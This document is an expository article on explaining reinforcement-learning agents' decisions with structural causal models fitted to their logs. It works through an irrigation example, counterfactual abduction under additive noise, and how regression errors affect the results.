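# Explaining an agent's decisions with structural causal models fitted to its trajectories: what the additive-noise assumption gives and where it fails

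## Agents, trajectories and structural causal models

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its environment (the state) and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number (the reward) and a new state. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. The result is often a neural network, and inspecting its weights does not reveal why the agent took a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning research tries to find such reasons. Some researchers place the agent's action in a causal model alongside the features of the state, then compute how the action would have changed had one feature been different.

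Wang, Meng and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022; journal version 2023), and a reader can check its simplest example by hand. *CausalXRL* (2026) extracts its own variables from the agent's experience, then infers which of them depend on which. It produces one overall graph and small local models for what-if questions. A case study in the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns how the environment moves from one state to the next, so its users can estimate what would have happened to the world under another action. Wang and colleagues include the action among the variables that the model explains, so they can estimate what the agent would have done in another state.

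### An agent that waters a field

Their running example is an agent that irrigates a crop. Each day it reads the humidity $H$, the crop weight $C$ and the solar radiation $D$, then chooses an amount of water $I$. It aims to maximize the yield at harvest. The logs also include rainfall $P$, which the agent does not read.

Researchers usually formalise such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for each next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and action $a$, and a reward $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the present state and action. The agent chooses actions using its policy $\pi$, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as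 the sequence $(s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$ of states, actions and rewards.

The Q-value $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For the irrigation agent, the Q-value of pouring a given amount today is a forecast of the harvest, assuming the agent waters by its usual rule on every later day.

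On one logged day, the rainfall was 0.07, the humidity 0.12, the crop weight 0.44 and the radiation 0.70. The agent poured 0.67 units of water. Why did it choose that amount?

### Equations with an unobserved term

An MDP describes chance with probabilities, while a structural causal model (SCM) uses equations with an extra noise input. Murphy points out that we can write any random transition in this second form, as $s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t, \varepsilon_t)$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. This matters for explanation because the noise had a definite value in each observed transition. An analyst can reuse that value in a counterfactual version of the transition, which probabilities alone don't allow.

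The standard definition, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give it, has four parts: a set of exogenous variables $U$, whose values come from outside the model; a set of endogenous variables $V$, which the model explains; one function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over $U$. Each function has the form

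$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}_i$, the "parents" of $V_i$, are the endogenous variables that cause it directly, and $U_i$ stands for whatever those parents leave out.

The irrigation field is a simulation, so Wang and colleagues could write its equations down exactly. Rainfall and radiation have no causes in the model, and each takes a random value between 0 and 1 every day. The other three variables obey

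$$H_t = 0.3\,H_{t-1} + 0.7\,P_t$$

$$C_t = C_{t-1} + 0.07\left[1 - (0.4\,H_t + 0.6\,I_{t-1} - D_t^2)^2\right] + U_C$$

$$I_t = (D_t^2 - 0.4\,H_t)(1.6\,C_t + 0.2)/0.6$$

(The original doesn't mark the day of the irrigation term in the crop equation. It has to be the previous day's water, since today's water depends on today's crop weight.) The crop grows fastest when humidity and water together match the square of the radiation. $U_C$ is a random bonus between 0 and 0.03 that represents unmeasured influences such as temperature or carbon dioxide. The last equation is the policy, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand for this example. They deliberately made it slightly wrong, so that it gives too little water to crops lighter than 0.5 and too much to heavier ones.

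Whether a variable is endogenous or exogenous depends on what the modeller can measure. A farmer with a thermometer could move part of $U_C$ into the model as a variable with its own equation. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a physician who prescribes without access to a patient's DNA. Their inventory example shows how a decision fits into an SCM, with the manager's order as a function of the stock level and an exogenous term for human error. For a trained agent, the exogenous term can hold deliberate randomness in the policy or an input missing from the log.

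The causal graph of an SCM has one node per endogenous variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. Here rainfall points to humidity, humidity and radiation point to crop weight, and all three features that the agent reads point to water. Other arrows run from yesterday's variables to today's. Wang and colleagues call this graph the "skeleton", a word that elsewhere means the graph without its arrowheads. The arrow from humidity to crop weight is an intra-state edge because it joins two state features at the same time step. The graph shows which variables enter each equation, but not the equation's form.

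### Three questions about the same field

In a log of many days, those on which the agent watered heavily tend to be sunny and dry, with a well-grown crop. This is an association, which we can estimate from the data without a causal model, as a conditional average such as $E(I \mid H = h)$. Using it to explain the agent's decisions is a problem because humidity carries over from one day to the next. A humid day is therefore also evidence that the previous day was humid, and the previous day's humidity affected how much the crop grew. The correlation between humidity and water thus reflects both the current day's humidity and the crop's earlier growth.

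Now suppose someone installs a humidifier that keeps the field's humidity at 0.5 whatever the weather. This intervention, written $do(H = 0.5)$, replaces the equation for humidity with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Humidity then carries no information about rain or about the previous day. The expected value of $I$ under the intervention, $E(I \mid do(H = 0.5))$, is an average over all possible values of the exogenous variables.

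A counterfactual question is about one day that has already happened. For example, on a day when the humidity was 0.12, the agent poured 0.67. How much would it have poured that day if the humidity had been 0.22 and the random noise had been the same?

These questions can have very different answers even when the answers all come from a single model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues show this with an imaginary clinic. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant patients ever show a certain symptom, which prompts doctors to prescribe a drug. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not, so the drug looks effective. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have survived had they taken it. The association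 between the drug and survival reflects the doctors' skill in choosing whom to treat.

Experiments can settle questions about interventions, but in general not questions about counterfactuals. The note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that nobody can take the subjects who received a drug and run them again without it. The same limit applies to the irrigation agent in a real field, because one can restart a simulator but cannot repeat a day in the field.

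### Abduction, action, prediction

Given a complete SCM, a three-step procedure due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl answers any counterfactual. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, set it out in roughly this form, for evidence $e$ and a variable $X$ that one imagines at the value $x'$:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the exogenous variables from the evidence, replacing the general distribution $p(u)$ with $p(u \mid e)$.
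2. **Action.** Replace the equation for $X$ with $X = x'$.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the altered equations, using the exogenous values from the abduction step.

Wang and colleagues merge the action and prediction steps, so their paper lists two steps for the same computation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that this procedure defines a counterfactual in an SCM and doesn't approximate some other fact in the model. The other two kinds of question are special cases. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that skipping abduction leaves a question about an intervention, and skipping action leaves one about association.

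To work out how much water the agent would have poured on the irrigation day if humidity had been 0.22, we need two numbers from the day before. Suppose the crop then weighed 0.36 and the agent poured 0.50. The first step is abduction. Without its random bonus, the crop equation gives a weight of 0.4286 for the irrigation day. The logged weight is 0.44, so the bonus must have been 0.0114. The policy formula gives 0.666, which matches the logged water to the last recorded digit, so the policy has no noise to recover. The action step sets humidity to 0.22. The prediction step reruns the crop equation with the same bonus of 0.0114, which gives a weight of 0.4407, and puts that weight and the new humidity into the policy. The agent would have poured 0.606.

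Rainfall stays at 0.07 in this calculation because an intervention changes only humidity and the variables it affects, as though the humidifier had run for that one day. In ordinary speech, "had it been more humid" might also mean "had it rained more" or "had yesterday been damper". *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops this other reading, which keeps all the equations and changes the background conditions. If the extra humidity came from damper weather the day before, the crop's earlier growth would also change, and the answer might too. Wang and colleagues use the interventional reading.

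The abduction step is easy to leave out by accident. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes this mistake in models that generate video of traffic. Given the history $H$ and a new action $a'$ for the car, such a model can generate a plausible continuation from $p(Y \mid H, a')$. But a counterfactual has to keep the other drivers moving as they really did, so it also requires $F^+$, the recording of what followed, and the target becomes $p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+)$.

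### Explaining one decision

Wang and colleagues want to explain a particular action in a particular state, and they argue that intervention alone cannot do this because it averages over the exogenous variables. An average over days with good and bad growing luck describes how the agent usually acts, but the question about 0.67 concerns a single day, when the luck was 0.0114. If the action also depended on something missing from the log, the explanation should keep that factor at the value it had that day.

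The usual alternative is a saliency score. It is the change in the action when one alters a single input to the policy and keeps all the others as they were, divided by the size $\delta$ of the alteration:

$$\frac{|\pi(s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(i)} + \delta, \dots, s^{(m)}) - a|}{\delta}$$

For the irrigation day, this means raising humidity to 0.22 while keeping the crop weight at 0.44. The agent then pours 0.6057, compared with 0.6064 in the counterfactual. The counterfactual amount is higher because damper air would have helped the crop grow slightly, and the policy gives heavier crops more water. This indirect effect is small because the crop weight hardly changes in a single day, but it can be large where one feature strongly affects another.

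Saliency is a causal measure, although Wang and colleagues describe it as associational and their own score as causal. Feeding an altered state to a policy is an intervention on all of its inputs at once, and the resulting change in output is a causal effect. The two scores differ in whether the other features may respond to the change. If the humidity sensor had misread by 0.1, the crop would have been unaffected, and saliency would correctly give what the agent would have poured. If the air itself had been damper, the crop would have responded, and the counterfactual score is the one to use. Wang and colleagues observe that the two scores agree when the feature affects no other feature, the policy is deterministic and there are no exogenous variables.

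Outside a simulation, the structural equations are unknown, so the method estimates them from the agent's logs. The analyst starts with a causal graph over the state features and the action, which Wang and colleagues take as given, and fits a regression that predicts each variable from its parents in the graph. For the decision being explained, the analyst uses each regression's residual, the observed value minus the predicted one, as the value of the exogenous variable. This is valid if the noise is additive: $V_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i) + U_i$. The analyst then changes one feature by a small amount and recomputes everything downstream of it, including the action, with the same residuals added back. The feature's importance for the decision is the distance between the new action and the logged one, divided by the size of the change in the feature.

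## Fitting one equation per variable from the logs

Wang and colleagues start with a log of the trained agent, with one tuple $(s, a, r, s')$ for each step. The policy can be good or bad, but it must stay fixed throughout the log. If the agent were still learning, the log would mix actions from many successive policies, and a regression of the action on the state would describe an average of those policies.

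The causal graph comes from background knowledge or from a separate discovery algorithm. Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of arrows. Intra-state arrows connect features within the same state, such as humidity to crop weight. Transition arrows run from one step's state and action to the next step's state, for example from yesterday's water to today's crop weight. Policy arrows run from the state features to the action.

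The analyst has to know the intra-state and transition arrows in advance. For the policy arrows, Wang and colleagues make every state feature a parent of the action. This is safer than leaving features out, because the regression can give a feature the policy ignores an effect close to zero, whereas omitting a feature the policy uses would push its influence into the residual.

The last step is to regress each variable on its parents. For the irrigated field this means three regressions:

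- today's humidity on yesterday's humidity and today's rainfall;
- today's crop weight on yesterday's weight, yesterday's water, today's humidity and today's radiation;
- today's water on today's humidity, crop weight and radiation.

Rainfall and radiation have no parents, so there is nothing to fit for them. None of the regressions uses the reward.

Wang and colleagues put all the days into the same table because they assume the mechanisms do not change over time. Their 1,000 irrigation trajectories supply 10,000 examples for each equation. Without this assumption, the analyst would need a separate crop equation for each day of the season, and each would have only a tenth of the data.

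### What a regression estimates

Suppose we predict a variable $V$ from its parents with some function $g$. Squared-error regression chooses the $g$ that makes the average of $(V - g(\mathrm{Pa}))^2$ as small as possible. Write $m(\mathrm{pa}) = E[V \mid \mathrm{Pa} = \mathrm{pa}]$ for the conditional mean, the average of $V$ among cases with the same parent values. The average error then splits into two parts:

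$$E\left[(V - g(\mathrm{Pa}))^2\right] = E\left[(V - m(\mathrm{Pa}))^2\right] + E\left[(m(\mathrm{Pa}) - g(\mathrm{Pa}))^2\right]$$

The cross term vanishes because $V - m$ averages to zero at any fixed values of the parents. Only the last term depends on $g$, and it is smallest when $g = m$, so with enough data and a flexible enough function, the regression estimates the conditional mean. Wang and colleagues do not say which loss function they used to train their neural networks, but squared error is the usual choice for numerical variables.

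A conditional mean is a fact about associations, and the additive-noise assumption turns it into a fact about causes. If $V = f(\mathrm{Pa}) + U$ and $U$ is independent of the parents, then

$$m(\mathrm{pa}) = f(\mathrm{pa}) + E[U]$$

so the regression recovers the causal function up to a constant. In the crop equation, the random bonus averages 0.015, so an ideal fit would sit that far above the true growth formula everywhere. This shift does no harm when we compare the crop's weight at two levels of humidity, since it cancels.

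The independence of $U$ matters much more. The bonus partly represents temperature, which the simulation draws separately from radiation. In a real field, sunny days also tend to be warm, so the fitted effect of radiation would include some of the growth that warmth causes. The fitted curve could still forecast the crop's weight very well, but it would mispredict the effect of shading the field on a warm day.

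### Why each equation can stand alone

Bareinboim and colleagues describe an environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms. In the irrigation example, how rain raises humidity does not depend on how the agent waters, so replacing the agent would not change the humidity equation.

This independence also simplifies the statistics. If the graph has no cycles and the exogenous variables are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable:

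$$p(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i p(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

The logarithm of this product is a sum, so if each term has its own parameters, fitting the terms separately gives the same result as fitting them together. With normally distributed noise of constant variance, maximising each term means minimising the squared error for that variable. The trajectory log contains the measured values of all the parents, so the crop regression can use the actual humidity instead of the humidity regression's output.

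An analyst can therefore use a neural network for one variable and a straight line for another, or replace one equation without changing the rest. But when the analyst chains the equations together, an error in one carries through to the result. To find how humidity affects water through the crop's weight, the analyst puts a new humidity into the crop equation and the resulting weight into the action equation. If the crop equation gives twice the true effect of humidity, the estimated indirect effect roughly doubles too, even if the action equation is perfect.

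### Four sets of logs

Wang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments: the field, the card game Blackjack, a car that must stop at a given point, and Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad.

| Environment | Policy | Regression | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | formula written by hand | small neural networks | 1,000 trajectories, 10,000 samples |
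| Blackjack | learned by Monte Carlo control | small neural networks | 50,000 trajectories, about 76,000 samples |
| Lunar Lander | learned with a deep Q-network | linear regression | 100 trajectories, about 25,000 samples |
| Car | full acceleration, then full braking | linear regression | not reported |

The neural networks have three fully connected layers with a hidden size of four and are trained for 50 passes through the data. An equation with three inputs, such as the one for water, has 41 parameters if the three layers include the output layer and 61 if they don't. Models this small suit environments with a handful of features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may struggle with images, where many variables interact in complex ways.

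Wang and colleagues use linear regression for the car because its physics is linear. The new velocity, for instance, is the old velocity plus acceleration times elapsed time. The policy, however, is not linear. It accelerates as hard as possible until the remaining distance falls to a threshold, then brakes as hard as possible. A linear action equation has a constant slope, so it would give each feature the same importance at every step. But Wang and colleagues report importance scores that are zero away from the switch to braking and peak around it. Applying the braking rule to the altered state produces this pattern, so they seem to have fitted only the car's physics and used the actual policy for the action.

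The car also shows what logs can leave undecided. Its state includes the distance from the start, $X$, and the distance to the goal, $D$, which always add up to the length of the road, $L$. Suppose we follow the blanket rule and fit an action equation with both as parents, $A = \alpha + \beta X + \gamma D$, leaving out velocity for simplicity. Since $D = L - X$ in every row of the log, this is the same as

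$$A = (\alpha + \gamma L) + (\beta - \gamma)X$$

The data determine the difference $\beta - \gamma$ but not the two coefficients separately. An equation that uses only $X$ fits exactly as well as one that uses only $D$, although the real policy uses only $D$. Neither more data from the same car nor a more flexible regression would help. The data still determine the effect of moving the car, which changes both distances, because that effect depends on $\beta - \gamma$, but they don't determine the effect of changing $D$ alone.

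### When actions are arrows

The earlier paper *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the action influence model, in which each arrow between state variables is labeled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it. Wang and colleagues instead make the action a node with its own equation.

Madumal and colleagues' main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. The number of allied units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains new units. They write this equation as $F_{A_n.A_m}(S, B)$, where $A_n$ is the number of units, $A_m$ is the training action, and $S$ and $B$ are the numbers of depots and barracks. A different equation gives the number of depots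 after the agent builds one.

Madumal and colleagues draw the graph by hand and fit the equations while the agent is still learning. They use experience replay, storing each step as a tuple of state, action, reward and next state and repeatedly drawing random batches of steps. Each step updates only the equations for the action the agent took, so a step in which it built a depot updates the depot equation but not the one for training units. The method works with any regression model, and they tried linear regression, decision trees and neural networks.

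It makes sense to fit the equations during training because they describe the environment. A new depot has the same effect whether an untrained or a trained agent builds it, provided that the parents in the graph capture everything relevant. Early exploration also helps because it provides data on the consequences of actions that the trained agent would rarely take. An equation for the action itself may not stay accurate, because training changes the policy.

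To explain why the agent took an action, Madumal and colleagues follow the arrows from the action to the rewards and report the first variable the action affects, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. For a "why not" question, they simulate the alternative action's chain and report where it differs from the actual one. In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The current state has one depot, while the simulated state for the alternative has three. The explanation is that the agent built the depot to have more depots, with the eventual goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

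Madumal and colleagues run these simulations without abduction. They set every state variable to its observed value, which they note makes the exogenous variables irrelevant, and then run the fitted equations forward. This predicts what the alternative would typically lead to from the present state.

For the irrigation agent, an action influence model can show that water increases the crop's weight, which increases the harvest. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure how much the crop's weight mattered to the decision and gives no information about humidity or radiation. Explaining what prompted an action requires an equation for the choice. However, Wang and colleagues' own importance scores don't show what the water is for, because that explanation requires the action's consequences.

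*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the action influence model, acknowledges that the structural equations model the environment and not the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The follow-up therefore adds a decision tree that predicts the agent's action from the state, with no more leaves than there are actions. The explanation keeps only the features on the tree's path that also lie on the action's causal chain. This restores an equation for the action, in the form of a tree. However, the tree learns from state-action pairs saved during training, so it partly describes earlier policies that the agent no longer follows.

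Labelling arrows with actions also requires a short list of actions, because each action needs its own equation. Madumal and colleagues say that their model cannot accurately handle continuous actions, so the irrigation agent would need a few fixed doses of water instead of a continuous amount. According to *CausalXRL*, Yu and colleagues later extended the approach to continuous actions by using a neural network to compute each action's contribution to an arrow.

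*CausalXRL* raises a different objection for games in which one player controls many units at once. An arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" would appear whenever those units attack the base, because attacking is all they can do, so a viewer learns little from it beyond what is already on the screen. And when dozens of units act in the same step, no single action can label a change in the enemy's strength. *CausalXRL* therefore fits its equations to strategic quantities such as unit counts, using sums of regression trees to predict how much each quantity will change.

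### Asking the policy directly

Wang and colleagues assume that the analyst has the policy, yet their general method fits an equation to imitate it. This is often unnecessary because each equation is separate, so the analyst can fit only the environment's equations, compute the altered state, and run the actual policy on it. For the irrigation agent, the analyst would use the crop regression to find the new crop weight, then put this weight and the new humidity into the watering formula.

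The gain is in the slope of the action equation, on which an importance score directly depends. In the true watering formula, each unit of extra humidity reduces the water by

$$\frac{0.4\,(1.6\,C + 0.2)}{0.6}$$

if the crop weight $C$ stays fixed. This is 0.24 for a crop weighing 0.1, 0.60 for the logged crop of 0.44, and 1.09 for a crop weighing 0.9. A linear regression would give one compromise value for all three. The error would be hard to notice, because adding the residual back makes the model reproduce the logged action exactly, whatever its slope. The residual would also look like the trace of an unobserved cause, although this policy has none.

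An analyst can also query the policy to settle questions that cannot be answered from the logs alone. For the car, the analyst can change the distance to the goal and keep the distance from the start fixed. Such a state never occurs on the road, but the policy still returns an action for it, and that action shows which of the two distances the policy uses.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, Mean RESP, that works entirely by such queries. It changes one or more features of the state and checks whether the policy picks a different action. Sometimes a feature matters only in combination with others, so the algorithm also changes additional features that would not alter the action by themselves. A feature scores lower the more of these additional changes it needs. For large state spaces the algorithm samples the changes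 at random, and it works on neural networks as well as on explicit rules. But it varies the features freely, without intra-state arrows, so it measures how the policy responds to its inputs, as a saliency score does, and leaves out how damp air would affect the crop.

An analyst who can run the agent as well as query it can also perturb its actions. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to each action before it takes effect and record the total reward. The random shifts break the link found in ordinary logs, where an action always comes with the state that prompted it and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Kekić and colleagues use the results to explain why a policy succeeds or fails over a whole episode, so their method complements an explanation of a single choice.

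### A causal model from a known MDP

If the agent plans with an explicit MDP, its causal model requires no regression. Nashed and colleagues build two causal models of the planner's own calculation.

The first model has three layers. The state features determine the state, which determines the action through the policy. The rewards and transition probabilities are exogenous variables. This model can show which current features led to the action.

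In the second model, the rewards and transition probabilities are endogenous, so an analyst can alter them. The equations are the ones that the planner solves to find the value of each state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the transition probability. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value. Changing one reward and solving the equations again shows whether the agent would have acted differently under that reward.

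Nashed and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves around a grid with four goals and can stop for repairs. When a repair gives a reward of −1, the robot's decision to turn left at a certain junction depends on the rewards at goals 1 and 3. When a repair gives a reward of 2, the decision depends only on the reward at goal 3, because the robot has learned to collect the repair reward repeatedly by returning for service and never visits goal 1. This change in the causes suggests that the repair reward was badly chosen.

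A regression on logs could not have revealed this, because the reward function was constant within each robot's log and a regression cannot estimate the effect of a constant. Mean RESP could not have revealed it by querying a neural network either, because a network does not expose its rewards and transition probabilities in a form that an analyst can change and interpret.

When the model is built from an MDP, the calculation is exact only for planning over a finite number of steps. Even then it can be too slow for large problems, so Nashed and colleagues also provide approximations. The method can explain the choice of an action, such as why the robot turned left, but not its outcome, such as why the robot then slipped into a different square. Explaining the outcome of a particular step requires equations with explicit noise, which a simulator's code can supply.

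Some agents come with a probabilistic model that predicts the future but is not a set of causal equations. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses any such model to sample alternative courses of events, then ranks the likely causes of the agent's decision. This method does not require a particular causal graph, but its explanations can only be as good as the model's predictions.

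### When logs are all one has

The analyst has to fit the action equation along with the others when nobody can query the policy. A company may release records of its agent's behaviour but not the agent, or engineers may have overwritten the version that made the decision. The analyst also has to fit this equation when the policy depends on a memory of earlier events that the log does not contain, because running the policy on the logged state alone would not reproduce its choice.

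Even when the policy is available, it may use different variables from the explanation. *CausalXRL* explains a strategy game, MicroRTS, in terms of counts such as the number of barracks. The agent reads a 16 × 16 map with 27 numbers for each square, 6,912 in all. To ask what it would do with one more barracks, an analyst would have to decide where on the map the building stands, how damaged it is and what it is producing. Many different maps fit the same counts, and the policy may act differently on each of them. A regression on the counts avoids this choice by averaging over the maps in the log. *CausalXRL* therefore describes its fitted models as surrogates for the policy's behaviour over the collected trajectories, not as accounts of its internal reasoning.

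## Recovering the unobserved causes by subtraction

Under additive noise, every logged value is the sum of what the parents contribute, $f(\mathrm{pa})$, and the exogenous term $u$. The log gives the value and its parents, and the regression supplies $f$, so the analyst can solve for the missing part:

$$u = v - f(\mathrm{pa})$$

This subtraction is the entire abduction step. In a general SCM, many exogenous values might be consistent with an observation, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them. Here only one value fits, so the distribution is a single point, as Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*. For the crop on the irrigation day, the subtraction was $0.44 - 0.4286 = 0.0114$.

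### Only the change in the prediction matters

To get the counterfactual, the analyst gives the equation new parent values $\mathrm{pa}'$ and adds the same noise back:

$$v' = f(\mathrm{pa}') + u = v + \left[f(\mathrm{pa}') - f(\mathrm{pa})\right]$$

Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models*, state the result in this form, with the conditional mean in place of $f$. The counterfactual value is the logged value plus the change in the prediction. Any term in $f$ that is the same in both cases cancels.

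In the crop equation, for example, yesterday's weight cancels. Growth depends on the gap between the moisture term, $0.4H + 0.6I$, and the squared radiation. This gap was 0.142 at the logged humidity of 0.12 and would have been 0.102 at a humidity of 0.22. The extra humidity would have added $0.07 \times (0.142^2 - 0.102^2)$, or about 0.0007, to the crop's weight.

The bonus is much less certain than the effect of the humidity. A logged weight of 0.44 could have been rounded from any value between 0.435 and 0.445, so the bonus could be anywhere from 0.0064 to 0.0164, but the effect of the humidity is 0.0007 in every case.

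When a change passes through several variables, the analyst applies the formula to each of them in causal order. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure to generate training problems for a neural network that predicts counterfactuals. It evaluates each equation once with the factual parents and once with the counterfactual parents, using the same noise value both times.

If nothing changes, the bracket is zero and the formula returns the logged value. Vishnubhatla and colleagues treat this as a requirement for any counterfactual method. But the bracket is then zero for every $f$, including a badly wrong one, so meeting the requirement is no evidence that the regression is right. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, found that models of categorical outcomes also passed this check perfectly, whether or not they had the right noise mechanism.

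### What the formula assumes

The short formula depends on four assumptions:

- The noise shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the parents are.
- The noise is independent of the parents.
- No two variables share a noise term.
- The regression has found $f$, up to a constant, at both the logged and the altered parent values.

The crop's bonus satisfies the requirement of an equal shift because it adds 0.0114 to the weight in dry or damp air. If the bonus came from warmth that helped crops only in damp air, the recovered value would be wrong for any other humidity. Schultheiss and Bühlmann give a compact contrast between $\sin(X) + \sin(H)$, where the hidden cause $H$ adds a fixed amount, and $\sin(X + H)$, where its effect depends on $X$. (A later section covers noise that does not simply add.)

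If the noise is not independent of the parents, the regression attributes a hidden cause's effect to a parent, as with the unrecorded warmth of sunny days. This dependence often comes from shared noise. For example, if unrecorded heat both dried the air and sped up growth, the noise terms for humidity and crop weight would both include it. In *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) require all the noise terms to be independent of one another because they assume that no hidden variable causes two observed ones. In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) notes that leaving out such a common cause can make the noise terms dependent.

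Subtraction can still work when a hidden cause affects two variables. In a graph without cycles, a variable's parents depend only on noise from further upstream. So if neither variable influences the other, even indirectly, each noise term can be independent of its own variable's parents. When both are, subtraction recovers both noise values correctly.

The last assumption must also hold at the altered values, which is easy to overlook. A regression can be accurate on every logged day and still be wrong about a combination of humidity and radiation that never occurred. When all four assumptions hold and the causal graph is known, the formula gives the only possible answer, though this uniqueness depends on assuming additive noise.

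### What a residual can stand for

Wang and colleagues interpret the exogenous variables as random noise, hidden features or randomness in the policy. In their Blackjack experiment, the noise in the player's hand is the value of the card just drawn. For an agent that sometimes acts at random, the noise in the action is the outcome of the agent's random draw.

The residual left by subtraction can come from randomness in the agent's actions, a variable missing from the log, or a regression with the wrong functional form, and subtraction alone can't distinguish them. Suppose an irrigation agent pours 0.05 more than the fitted action equation predicts. If the agent adds random variation to its actions, there is no further reason for the extra water, and the agent might pour a different amount in an identical state. If the agent reads a soil thermometer that the log omits, the temperature is a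 reason for the decision, and an explanation that lists only humidity, crop weight and radiation is incomplete. If the regression has the wrong functional form, the 0.05 is an error in the fitted equation and doesn't correspond to any real cause.

How we interpret the noise also affects whether the explanation applies to future decisions. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) discuss this for people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. If the noise mostly reflects lasting facts about the applicant, it makes sense to hold it fixed. If it reflects circumstances that may change before the next application, Karimi and colleagues suggest averaging over it. Similarly, the logged card explains a Blackjack player's decision in that hand, but we shouldn't expect the same card in the next one.

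### Errors in the regression

Let $\hat f$ be the fitted function and $e = \hat f - f$ its error. The estimated noise is then $\hat u = u - e(\mathrm{pa})$, and the error in the counterfactual is

$$\hat v' - v' = e(\mathrm{pa}') - e(\mathrm{pa})$$

An error can do harm only if it differs between the two points, whatever its size.

Suppose a plant's daily growth in grams is $8x - x^2$ plus luck, where $x$ is the litres of water it receives that day. On five days, it receives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 litres, and the luck is 1, −2, 0, 2 and −1. The recorded growth is 1, 5, 12, 17 and 15 grams. How much would the plant have grown on the 3-litre day if it had received 4 litres?

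| Model | Prediction at 3 litres | Residual | Prediction at 4 litres | Counterfactual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 15 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Least-squares straight line | 14 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Line segments joining all five points | 17 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The straight line underfits, so its residual of 3 contains 2 grams of luck and 1 gram of growth that the line failed to capture. It also assumes that water keeps helping at the same rate, so it overestimates the benefit of the fourth litre. The joined segments overfit, treating all the luck as an effect of water. They leave no residual and imply that an extra litre would have reduced growth, when it would have increased it. A function that was 5 grams too high everywhere would give a residual of −3 but still produce the correct answer of 18.

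*The Causal Round Trip* (2025) separates these estimation errors from reconstruction errors, where a model fails to reproduce the original observation from the noise it recovered. It presents a method without reconstruction error, so that only estimation error remains. Subtraction has no reconstruction error either, but if the real noise isn't additive, the answer can still be wrong, even with unlimited data.

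Karimi and colleagues measured how such errors affect recommended changes in simulations, where they could check each change against the true equations. Recommendations from linear regression worked every time when the true equations were linear, but only 54% of the time when they were nonlinear with additive noise. Recommendations from a more flexible kernel regression worked 91% of the time on the nonlinear equations and 90% on the linear ones. Karimi and colleagues attribute its shortfall relative to linear regression on the linear equations to overfitting. In a larger simulation of loan approval with a linear classifier, the success rates were 19% for linear regression and 41% for kernel regression.

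Wang and colleagues' irrigation networks are so small that underfitting is a bigger risk than overfitting. The bonus is also small compared with the crop's weight, so a 1% error in the predicted weight of 0.4286 would change the recovered bonus by more than a third.

### Residuals from held-out data

An overfitted regression absorbs the noise from the days it was fitted to. The remedy is to fit the equation on some of the data and compute residuals on the rest. For the plant, we can leave out the 3-litre day and join the remaining points. The segment from 2 to 4 litres then predicts 13.5 grams at 3 litres, which gives a residual of 3.5 and a counterfactual of 18.5, much closer to the true 18. This doesn't fix underfitting. A straight line fitted without that day still gives a counterfactual of about 20.6. Leaving out the 3-litre day also doesn't remove the 4-litre day's noise from the prediction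 at 4 litres, so the good result here is partly due to chance.

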